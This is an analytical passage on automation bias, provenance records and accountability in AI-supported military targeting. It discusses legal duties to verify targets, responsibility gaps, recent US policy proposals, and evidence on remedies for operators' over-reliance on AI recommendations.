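The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because people tend to check answers that look doubtful. In the experiment with different displays of uncertainty, participants clicked on links for 20 per cent of wrong answers and 12 per cent of right ones. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the AI would have been wrong in about 63 per cent of the cases where people clicked and 48 per cent of the cases where they didn't. Participants could therefore have made more errors in the cases they checked,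 even if checking had helped them.

A fairer test would choose operators at random and ask them to open the raw data. Suppose the request raises the share who open it from 30 to 70 per cent and lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 52 to 40 per cent. The request has then led to 40 more checks and 12 fewer errors per 100 operators, so about 30 per cent of the additional checks prevented an error. This calculation is valid only if the request works entirely by getting operators to open the data. If it also makes them more suspicious of the system, the calculation will overstate how many errors the checks prevented.

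### What the logs leave out

Operators also use knowledge that the software does not record. An analyst who has watched a compound for months may recognise a wrong label and reject it without opening a file. The log would record a decision without a check, although the analyst knew more than any of the files could have shown.

Conversations can hide the system's influence in the same way. If an analyst tells a commander that "there are launchers at the site", and the claim came from an AI label, the commander's own log may contain no AI output. Rogers and Crisan include people's goals, tasks and documentation in what a trace should capture. A short note of each briefing would supply some of the missing information, but staff in a busy headquarters will not write down every exchange, and their notes may leave out the remark that mattered most.

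Monitoring can also change what people do. If a unit ranks analysts by how many source files they open, they can improve their scores by opening each file for a second or two. These clicks would raise the checking rate without adding anything of value, much as the random codes raised the scores in the experiment by Amin and colleagues. If a unit rewards overruling the system, analysts could reject good recommendations to look diligent.

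People may also check more carefully when they know someone is watching, so logs from an exercise could overstate how much they check on an ordinary night shift. The Berlin students worked for a few hours, after the researchers told them to check every diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues note that the effects of experience with a system usually develop over months or years.

The participants in these studies were mostly students, radiologists and users of chatbots or other online tools. The studies don't show whether such measures work for military operators, or whether any armed force has validated them. To validate the measures, a force could log how much operators check during normal work, plant errors in a later exercise, and see whether the operators who had checked less were the ones who missed the errors. It would also have to test the scores on a second group of operators before using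 them to judge anyone, because a pattern found in 23 people may not appear in another 23.

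## Why does accountability depend on knowing where information came from?

Records of what operators opened, and where each claim came from, can help armed forces measure reliance. After a mistaken strike, investigators can also use them to decide who should answer for it. The argument that investigators need such records has three premises.

1. A person's responsibility for a mistaken decision depends on what they knew, what they could have checked and what they were obliged to check.
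2. An AI decision-support system can obscure all three.
3. A provenance record can recover part of them.

If the premises are true, investigators will often need a provenance record to assign responsibility correctly after a mistake involving AI. Without one, they can still blame somebody, such as whoever gave the last approval, but that may be the wrong person.

### Does responsibility depend on what people knew?

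The first premise fits how most people assign blame. An officer who attacks a clinic because of a skilful forgery deserves less blame than one who attacks it after watching patients go in.

Some people have to answer for things they neither knew about nor could have prevented. Navies often relieve captains whose ships run aground, even if the captain was asleep at the time. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* takes a similar view of targeting, arguing that machines do not inherit command responsibility. The US Army's targeting manual makes commanders the final approval authority. The commander therefore has to answer for a strike with or without a provenance record, but that doesn't establish whether the commander did anything wrong, or whether an analyst, a database owner or a supplier did something worse.

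The premise also leaves out the power to act. An analyst may know that an entry is old and have a duty to check it, but also have orders to clear the whole list within an hour. To judge the analyst fairly, investigators also need to know what the analyst could have done about the problem.

### How software can hide what people knew

A target file rarely shows what its reader knew about the software. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow. A commander who had seen those figures and still relied on a tank label in winter took a known risk, but the file would look the same if the commander had heard only that the software was well tested and so did not know the risk.

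Software can also make it hard to see that something needs checking. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that decision-support systems turn complex judgements into numerical thresholds, which can steer commanders towards the system's recommendation. If a summary gives a site a score of 0.82 but leaves out the date of the image, the reader has little reason to ask for a newer image.

It can become unclear who must check information when several people and programs share the work. The analyst may believe that the database office keeps entries current, while that office believes that analysts compare each entry with a recent image. According to Just Security, existing law still places responsibility on people, but it is harder to determine who is responsible when flawed data, wrong outputs, operator error and poor oversight combine.

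Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reportedly AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. If that is correct, investigators could not even start to find out which model produced the advice or what the operator saw.

These problems also occur without AI. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. CIA staff had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake had the wrong location for the embassy. Human staffs also forget conversations and lose papers, whereas software can log every step automatically. The second premise is therefore true mainly of systems not set up to keep good records. AI still makes the problem larger, because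 it adds steps to each decision and produces far more decisions to reconstruct.

### What a record can recover

The third premise says only that a record can recover part of what investigators need. The table shows which parts.

| Question about a person | What a record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What did they know? | The items and warnings on their screen, and which ones they opened | Whether they understood or believed them |
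| What could they have checked? | Which other sources existed, and how long it took to get them | Sources that nobody had connected to the system |
| What were they obliged to check? | The orders, procedures and deadlines in force | Whether those orders were lawful or sensible |
| What could they have done? | Whether they could reject the target or refer it to someone else | Whether pressure made a refusal unrealistic |

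Investigators could answer at most the first two questions from a graph that contains only data. Obligations come from law and orders, so the record must also include the procedure that applied that day and any quota or deadline. Otherwise investigators will see that an analyst skipped a check, but not that a superior had told the whole shift to skip it.

### The legal duty to verify a target

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main rules on protecting civilians from attack. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which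 binds every state. The US military's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. A two-day check may be feasible for a warehouse but not for a missile launcher that is about to fire. Provenance records can help settle whether a check was feasible. If they show that a warehouse entered the target list three weeks before the strike, a commander can hardly argue that there was no time to verify it.

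Courts judge commanders on the information available when they decided, not on what emerged later. The usual precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected a Soviet advance. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had seemed real to him.

This rule protects honest commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not let them ignore evidence. Britain's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to the commander, which can include much more than the commander read. After a strike, an investigator therefore needs to know which other sources staff could have reached in time. The investigator can't learn this from an AI summary, but often can from a record that links to dated sources.

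Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply the duty of precaution to AI-supported targeting. They reject the view that such systems need little legal attention because they simply aid humans. They argue that the speed and scale of targeting, system errors and users' cognitive biases could together lead armed forces to break the law.

The argument concerns the risk of violations, because automation bias does not itself break any rule. An operator who trusts a label too much still complies with Article 57 if they make every feasible check, but probably does not if that trust leads them to skip one. If no further check was feasible, the operator may have complied even if the label was wrong, but a commander would still have to decide whether the remaining doubt was too great to attack.

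Relying too little on software can also fall short of this duty. If software could have compared old and new images of a site within minutes, staff who refused to use it may not have done everything feasible. The same applies to a commander who dismisses a correct warning from the software. A record would help establish whether the tool was available and what it reported.

### When is a mistaken strike a crime?

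Failing to verify a target is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. To commit the crime of attacking civilians, a person has to mean to attack civilians, so someone who carelessly but honestly believes the target is military usually hasn't committed it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

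In a hypothetical case, an AI summary describes a building as a military depot, a commander approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a clinic.

| What the record shows about the commander | Duty to verify | Crime of attacking civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Read and believed a message that the building was now a clinic | Broken | Probably |
| Saw a warning that the entry was ten years old, had a week to check it, and ordered no check | Probably broken | Unlikely at the ICC, but arguable under the recklessness standard |
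| Saw what looked like recent reports from two separate sources, with no warning | Probably met | No |

All three commanders received the same recommendation and approved it. Only evidence of what each commander saw, and when, can show which one probably committed a crime, which was careless, and which made a reasonable mistake. In the last case, investigators could also use the record to find whoever knew that the entry was old or designed a summary that left out its date.

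Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes committed by people under their control, if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule doesn't fit software well, because a program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. But it could apply if analysts used a program to approve strikes on people they knew to be civilians. Complaints that had reached the commander, or reports showing implausibly quick approvals, would then be evidence of what the commander should have known.

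A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no one identifies a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, it may have to pay compensation for violations. But someone still has to establish that the attack broke a rule. If that rule is the duty to verify, the finding again depends on what information was available.

After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, officials could distinguish between the responsibility of the aircrew, senior leaders and CIA officers because they had traced the wrong address back to the people who produced it. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded in 2000 that the aircrew bore no responsibility for receiving the wrong target. It also advised against criminal charges for senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded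 six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to the embassy and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

### Can AI leave nobody responsible?

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and users of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they can't control. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this to autonomous weapons, arguing that the programmer can't foresee the weapon's choices, the commander doesn't control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

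With decision support, a person approves each strike, but the accountability gap can still arise if that person had no realistic way to discover the error, like the commander who saw two apparently separate reports.

Critics of the responsibility gap argument reply that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing each mistake. A commander who knows that a classifier is wrong in 5 per cent of cases can't tell which labels are wrong, but still chooses to use it. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that such machines work under human supervision, so the people who supervise and update them remain responsible. Isaac Taylor (2021) argues that organisations may be responsible as groups even when no member is fully to blame.

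These replies are persuasive for risks that someone knew about and accepted, but less so if the commander never received the 5 per cent figure. A record of who received the test results would help show whether the commander accepted the risk or the supplier concealed it.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. When a light on the control panel went out, operators thought a valve had closed. But the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck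 open. The panel's designers had given the operators good reason to make this mistake.

Elish's account implies that an organisation may blame someone even when no one is clearly at fault. An army could discipline an analyst for a 20-second approval without ever examining who had set the pace.

### Tracing data and tracing responsibility

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) use "tracing" in another sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, for example by not engaging a vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them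 responsible for its effects.

The idea of tracing an outcome to an earlier decision comes from theories of moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but the driver was in control when deciding to drink and drive, so we can trace the crash to that decision. With a targeting system, the decision that matters may likewise have come months before the strike, when someone bought the software or set a quota.

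Tracing data to its sources does not establish responsibility in this sense. Suppose investigators have a complete record of a mistaken strike, from the commander's approval through an AI summary to a ten-year-old image, with the name of the person responsible for each step. The analyst who stored the image expected someone else to update it. The engineers who designed the summary did not know that images could be so old. The commander could not have known that the summary left out dates. The investigators may find nobody who could have understood how the parts would fail together.

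In a second headquarters, nobody recorded sources. A general there received a warning that one entry in ten on the software's list was wrong, and then signed an order to approve the whole list. Investigators can easily trace the outcome of a particular strike to the general, even though they can't trace the data behind it.

The tracing condition may be too easy to satisfy. An army could train one officer, have them sign a statement that they understand the system, and blame them for every failure. Defenders can reply that a signature doesn't prove understanding. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would give that person a strong reason to ask for dates and error rates before the strike. Holding them accountable would be fair only if they could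 get this information and refuse to proceed without it.

The condition may also be too hard to satisfy, since perhaps nobody can fully understand a combination of a commercial language model, several classifiers and a decades-old database. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish several responsibility gaps, including one in culpability, meaning who deserves blame, and one in public accountability, meaning whether officials can explain what happened. A provenance record may help much more with public accountability. With the complete record described above, the army could tell the victims' families how the strike happened, and correct the summary, even if no one deserved punishment.

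### What the US, the UK and NATO have promised

All three have adopted principles that bear on tracing, but only the American and NATO principles use the term itself.

| Source | What it promises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, "traceable" principle (2020) | Relevant staff understand AI systems, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and documentation | Departmental policy |
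| UK Ministry of Defence, "responsibility" and "understanding" principles (2022) | Clear human responsibility for AI systems, and appropriate understanding of their outputs | Ministry policy, with a 2024 directive on how to apply it |
| NATO, "explainability and traceability" principle (2021) | AI applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures | Agreed by member states, and kept in the 2024 revision of NATO's AI strategy |

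None of these texts clearly requires a military to be able to reconstruct an individual decision. A programme office could largely meet the American principle by documenting how it trained and tested a model, without keeping the image behind a particular target entry. Words such as "appropriate" also let the institutions decide how much is enough. The institutions can change the policies on their own, and victims would find the policies hard to enforce in court.

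It is unclear how much the 2020 American principle still affects practice. In January 2026 a memorandum from the US defence secretary set timelines for seven AI projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. President Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. The directive does not cover decision support, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) notes that the June memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who should provide it.

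Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in UK targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A record that covers only the target's identity could provide much of the information the legal adviser needs but little of what the policy adviser needs, because the policy question may depend on an ally's likely reaction or a local community's willingness to cooperate.

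### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed turning some of these promises into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. According to Just Security, Section 1524 of the House version would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. The updated directive would also have to include requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability. This would close the gap in the directive, although the Pentagon would still write the detailed rules.

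The Senate committee's version would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to supervise or stop the use of force and to understand the operational context. It would also create a repository of AI failures. The same bill urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

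Separate bills from several senators went further on records. Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI, and Adam Schiff's would require a designated accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Just Security objects that the bills give little guidance on what information the Pentagon must keep to reconstruct a decision. This omission is serious because a file containing only the commander's name, the time and the word "approved" is a record of a targeting decision, but it would not have helped anyone find the old entry behind the Minab strike.

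Negotiators worked from the Senate committee's bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiators' compromise text on 8 December. The provisions described here come from the earlier versions, and the compromise may have changed or dropped them.

### What Congress heard in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru's summary of the article as it appeared in Defense News, AI shortens the process so much that it becomes hard to establish whether an operator meaningfully distinguished military from civilian targets before a strike.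 The article also asked whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a real choice. A record of sources would mainly help investigators judge the information, and they would need staffing records and orders to judge the time and authority.

This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that studies human rights but does not draft legislation. Its notice gives no date for the hearing, but the documents submitted for the record include a newspaper article from 24 August 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside experts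 fear than of how headquarters check targets.

### Would the records protect the people at the top?

A log usually contains more about junior staff than about their superiors, because junior staff do more of their work in the software. Suppose a log records that an analyst approved a target at 02:14 after looking at it for 20 seconds, but doesn't include the commander's spoken instruction to finish the list by dawn. Every entry is correct, but investigators get a misleading picture of who was at fault, and the analyst takes the blame.

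However, the analyst could be worse off without a log. Investigators would still know who approved the target, but the analyst could not prove that the software had hidden the image's age or that colleagues were approving targets at the same speed. A record can also protect people who raised doubts, such as the analyst who reportedly noted the change at the Minab school in 2019. Its effect on junior staff depends largely on whether it includes their superiors' instructions, quotas and staffing decisions.

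Institutions can also use records to defend themselves. An army could answer every complaint by showing that a trained person had approved the strike. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted in Small Wars Journal, warns that without accountability mechanisms the Senate provision may preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control weakens. An army that expects its records to be embarrassing may prefer not to keep any.

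One response would be to let a missing record count against the institution. Judges in some civil cases can already infer that a document would have harmed the side that destroyed it. An internal inquiry could similarly presume that a headquarters had not verified a target if the headquarters failed to keep the required evidence. This presumption would be unfair in a criminal trial, where prosecutors have to prove guilt, and to an analyst who had no control over the logs.

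### Accountability to whom, if the records are secret?

Targeting records can reveal informants and satellite capabilities, so armed forces have good reason to classify most of them. Secret records can still support a court martial, an inspector general's inquiry or a closed session of a congressional committee. They are much less useful to a victim's family or to a government whose citizens died. China rejected the American explanation of the Belgrade bombing, and outsiders could not inspect the records behind that explanation.

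A military can explain a mistake publicly without publishing everything. The British defence ministry published a summary of the 2003 Tornado inquiry, from which the public could learn what had gone wrong. A military could release a similar account of where a wrong label came from, who could have checked it and what has changed since, without naming an informant. But if the headquarters that made the mistake also wrote the summary, readers would have little reason to trust its decisions about what to leave out. An independent reviewer with the right clearance would have to compare the summary with the records.

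### Would keeping records slow operations down?

Software can log a source or the time of an approval almost instantly, but a person needs much longer to read the source. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of the chatbot Grok contributed to Maven workflows used to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. Checking each target for half an hour would have taken 1,000 hours, or about 11 people at a time working around the clock. That is far fewer than the 2,000 people in the older targeting cell that the Army compared with Maven, although the checkers would also need suitable skills and access to the evidence.

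Extra staff can keep up the overall pace, but they can't remove the delay for a single urgent target. If a launcher is about to fire on friendly troops, people may die during a half-hour delay, and refusing to act on good advice until the file is complete would be a form of under-reliance. Commanders could act first in such cases and require staff to complete the record afterwards. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to do this when the target is a building that has been on a list for years.

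Summers accepts that Western militaries can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign it and use the same technology to improve it. For example, software could assemble the dates and origins of all the evidence for a target before an adviser opens the file. This would save time, but the adviser would depend on another automated summary, which could also be wrong.

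### What if nobody exercised any judgement?

Records of approval are poor evidence of judgement, because careful and careless operators both click "approve" on valid targets. In an open letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies called for operators to have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgement instead of "rubber-stamping" a machine's recommendations. A law that required only a recorded approval would fall well short of that standard.

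Asking operators to write down their reasons would help somewhat, because an investigator could compare them with the evidence that was on the screen. But under pressure, people would soon paste in the same sentence each time or let a language model write it. The number of recommendations a unit rejects may be more informative. If a unit approved 3,000 recommendations in a month and rejected none, either the system was extraordinarily accurate or the unit was approving recommendations without really judging them. If the unit's own tests had found that one recommendation in ten was wrong, about 300 of those approvals were probably mistakes, and a commander who received both figures would find it hard to justify not investigating.

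## What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost?

A commander whose unit approves nearly everything could tell staff to be more sceptical. Suppose a system makes 950 right recommendations and 50 wrong ones, and staff accept 98 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. After a stern warning, they accept 94 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. They now accept 10 fewer wrong recommendations but also reject 38 more right ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell right advice from wrong, is still about 1.8, so they have become less willing to accept advice without getting better at judging it.

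This warning does more good than harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation is at least about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true when deciding whether to strike a house, but often isn't when deciding whether to intercept an incoming missile. If staff had learned to recognise the system's mistakes, they could have avoided the same 10 errors without rejecting any more right recommendations. Remedies differ in how much they improve people's judgement and how much they only make people more cautious.

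| Remedy | How it could work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on system errors | People learn when the system fails | Training time, and distrust if failures dominate |
| Reliability figures for the conditions at hand | People adjust their trust to the situation | Many more tests |
| Explanations | People notice flaws in the reasoning | A more persuasive case for wrong advice |
| Human judgement first | The advice can't shape the first view | Time, and reluctance to change an answer |
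| Prompts to seek contrary evidence | People look for reasons to reject the advice | Interruptions that people learn to ignore |
| Source and date beside each claim | Checking takes less effort | More to read, and secrets to protect |
| Second review | Someone else catches the error | Staff, delay, and less care by the first reviewer |
| Limits on pace or volume | People have time to check | Fewer or later decisions |

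### Training people on the system's failures

Most controlled trials of these remedies come from civilian work, especially medicine. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, Nourani and colleagues varied whether people saw an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A training course that mainly shows spectacular failures could therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

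Trainees also need to see different kinds of failure, because experience with one may not help with another. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, students who had experienced missed alarms in training were much better at noticing a later one, but they did not check false diagnoses more thoroughly. Matzen and colleagues, whom Romeo and Conti cite, found that people had more difficulty noticing targets an AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. A course that covered only false alarms, such as mislabelled trucks, would therefore leave out the errors that are harder to notice.

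Knowledge of the subject seems to help too. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI advice about wounds, though they may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Expertise offers only partial protection. The most experienced of Dratsch's 27 radiologists read about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

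A warning is much easier to give than a course. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who used an AI dashboard to select job applicants checked its advice more when they knew it might contain errors, and that checking more thoroughly improved their decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the outcome made no significant difference. This suggests that reminding officers that they are accountable will achieve little unless they also learn what to look for.

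Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and their account of Tesla's driver-assistance software illustrates what can happen without them. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars, acknowledging that the controls on its Autosteer feature might not prevent misuse. It sent out a software update with more prominent alerts, but drivers got no training beyond a written summary they could skip. US regulators opened a new investigation the following April. Military suppliers can also change a model with an update, so a qualification should cover a particular version, and operators should take a short new test when the system's typical errors change.

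### Reliability figures and explanations

A single accuracy figure can mislead operators even if it is correct. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in snow, and a tenth of its test images show snow, its overall accuracy is 90.5 per cent. An analyst who applies that figure in all weather will trust the labels far too much in snow and slightly too little in clear weather. Giving analysts a separate figure for each condition could correct both mistakes.

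The West Point cadets responded to a description of how well tested their adviser was, so such information can influence military users. But Romeo and Conti report that when Tatasciore and Loft gave people feedback meant to match their trust to a system's performance, it did not help. Testers also need many images to produce an accuracy figure that operators can rely on. If a model labels 15 of 20 snowy images correctly, its measured accuracy is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 89 per cent.

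Explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias, and have sometimes increased it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a game and a mock radiology exercise (*The effects of explanations on automation bias*). People who received explanations were no less prone to automation bias, and in some cases more so, but they worked faster and often got more answers right.

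When an AI is usually right, explanations that lead people to accept more of its advice can make them more accurate overall but also more biased, because they accept more of its wrong advice too. Changing the amount of detail in the explanations doesn't reliably solve this. In the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations added to people's mental load, very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong advice, and offering a choice of formats did not significantly improve their ability to spot errors.

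Persuasive explanations are useful when people rely too little on advice. In the hotel-review experiment, people accepted more of the right advice when it came with explanations. A commander should therefore find out whether a unit relies too much or too little on its software before adding explanations to it.

### Asking for a human judgement first

The evidence for cognitive forcing is better. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three forms of it with two simpler designs that showed explanations or the AI's uncertainty. The forcing designs made people request the advice, wait for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups relied on it significantly less than people using the simpler designs. When the AI was right, the groups performed similarly, so forcing seems to have improved people's judgement rather than just making them cautious.

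The participants nevertheless trusted and preferred the simpler designs, which required less thought. A military that chooses software based on user preference could easily pick the version that leaves more errors uncorrected.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't always improve their decisions. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate overall, but more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who answered first sometimes stuck to their own view when the AI disagreed, or became too trusting after it agreed. Which order is better therefore depends partly on how often the system errs. Suppose that seeing the advice first raises accuracy from 92 to 96 per cent when the advice is right, and lowers it from 65 to 45 per cent when it is wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, seeing the advice first is better as long as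 fewer than one recommendation in six is wrong.

An analyst can easily label a short drone clip before seeing the software's label, but can't give a first answer about an image that a filter has already discarded. Staff could reduce those omission errors by examining a random sample of the discarded images. If they looked at 300 and found no launchers, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the discarded images contained one. Among 100,000 discarded images, almost 1,000 could still contain launchers, so the sample would only reveal a filter that fails often.

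### Prompts, sources and dates

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that would make people think before they defer to an AI. A reflection machine questions users about their decision instead of giving them an answer. A defeater is information that gives users a reason to doubt the AI's advice, such as a recent image showing a playground at a supposed depot. They expect both tools to reduce automation bias, but this expectation doesn't establish how well either would work in a headquarters.

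A defeater seems more promising for target lists because it can be reserved for recommendations that there is a specific reason to doubt. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a question on every one would interrupt staff 1,000 times, and they would soon click through without thinking. If software instead flagged 100 recommendations and 35 of those were wrong, staff would have good reason to read each flag. But the other 15 errors would carry no flag, and staff might forget that unflagged recommendations can be wrong. The functions added to Maven after Minab create the same risk.

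Even frequent, correct alerts can fail to prevent over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel.

Showing a source and date beside each claim would make it easier to check, but there seems to be little direct experimental evidence on whether this changes decisions. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked less when a dashboard combined data into a few summary figures, although their decisions did not get worse. A date would have been easy to display before the Minab strike, but commanders reportedly overrode warnings that the entries were old. Staff who can see that a record needs checking must also be given the time and authority to check it.

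### Does a second check help?

A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first one decided. If the file already shows a colleague's approval and the AI's label, the reviewer has two reasons to agree before looking at the evidence. A blind review avoids this but takes nearly twice as much staff time. A headquarters could reserve it for recommendations that rest on a single source or could endanger many civilians.

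Using a second AI is cheaper, and it can catch errors the first one made in processing good data. But if a record is outdated, the second AI can't tell that from the record itself. The two models may also have learned from similar images, and so make similar mistakes.

| When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong | Chance that a label is right if both models agree |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time (unrelated errors) | 98.8% |
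| 70% of the time | 92.6% |
| Always | 90% |

In the last case, the second model adds nothing. A buyer needs to know how often the second model is right when the first is wrong, which testers can measure on images with known answers. A less accurate model that reads a recent image may be a better check than a more accurate one that reads the same old image as the first model.

Adding a second AI to check for errors can also backfire if staff relax because of it. Suppose staff alone catch 60 per cent of 50 errors and miss 20. If a second AI removes 16 of the 50 first, but staff then catch only 30 per cent of the remaining 34, about 24 errors get through. Testers should therefore measure how many errors get past the staff and both systems together.

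### Time, staff and the authority to refuse

Giving people more time can reduce the influence of wrong advice. A study by Cao and colleagues, also included in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people with less time for their final decision anchored more strongly on the AI's suggestion, while those who had longer to study the case beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect varied by task, and people were better at resisting the AI's suggestions in spatial reasoning, even when time was short.

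Armed forces can give analysts time to check recommendations by hiring more people or by limiting how many recommendations each person handles. The limit should be on how many recommendations an analyst may approve, because analysts who must still clear a full list will approve the rest without checking them. Immediate threats would need a separate procedure.

Staff also need the authority to refuse a system's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues recount how faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The organisation was readier to believe that hundreds of them had stolen money than that its software was faulty. The software was not AI, but the case shows that people who notice an error may be unable to correct it if their superiors treat the system as infallible. An analyst who doubts a target should be able to return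 it without penalty, and a named officer should have to answer the objection before the target goes forward. The drawback is that mistaken objections will delay some valid strikes.

A policy that favours human judgement does not guarantee safety. Kahn and colleagues describe the US Army's management of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's management of Aegis as biased towards the human. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft, but an Aegis crew also shot down an airliner whose track the system had recorded correctly.

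### Testing before purchase and review after errors

An acquisition test that measures only the software's accuracy can miss how its errors impair people's judgement. In a study of 30 physicians by Bond and colleagues, wrong computer diagnoses cut cardiology fellows' accuracy from about 85 to 42 per cent, and other physicians' from 86 to 27 per cent. A useful military test would compare the software alone, operators alone, and operators with the software on the same cases. It would include bad weather, missing data and tired staff, and would count both the wrong advice operators accepted and the correct advice they rejected.

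Testing one system doesn't show how staff will treat the next. Duan and colleagues found that people tend to transfer the trust they have learned with one AI to others, which they rarely do with human teammates. A unit that has worked for a year with an excellent image classifier may therefore trust a new, much weaker report-writing tool too readily.

If a headquarters investigates only mistaken strikes, it will study only cases in which someone trusted the system too much, and each review will push staff towards rejecting more recommendations. To avoid this, it should also examine a random sample of the recommendations that staff rejected. It could then tell staff, for example, that they had accepted 12 of 30 wrong recommendations and rejected 90 of 600 right ones, which would be more useful than an account of one mistaken strike.

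### What governments have promised

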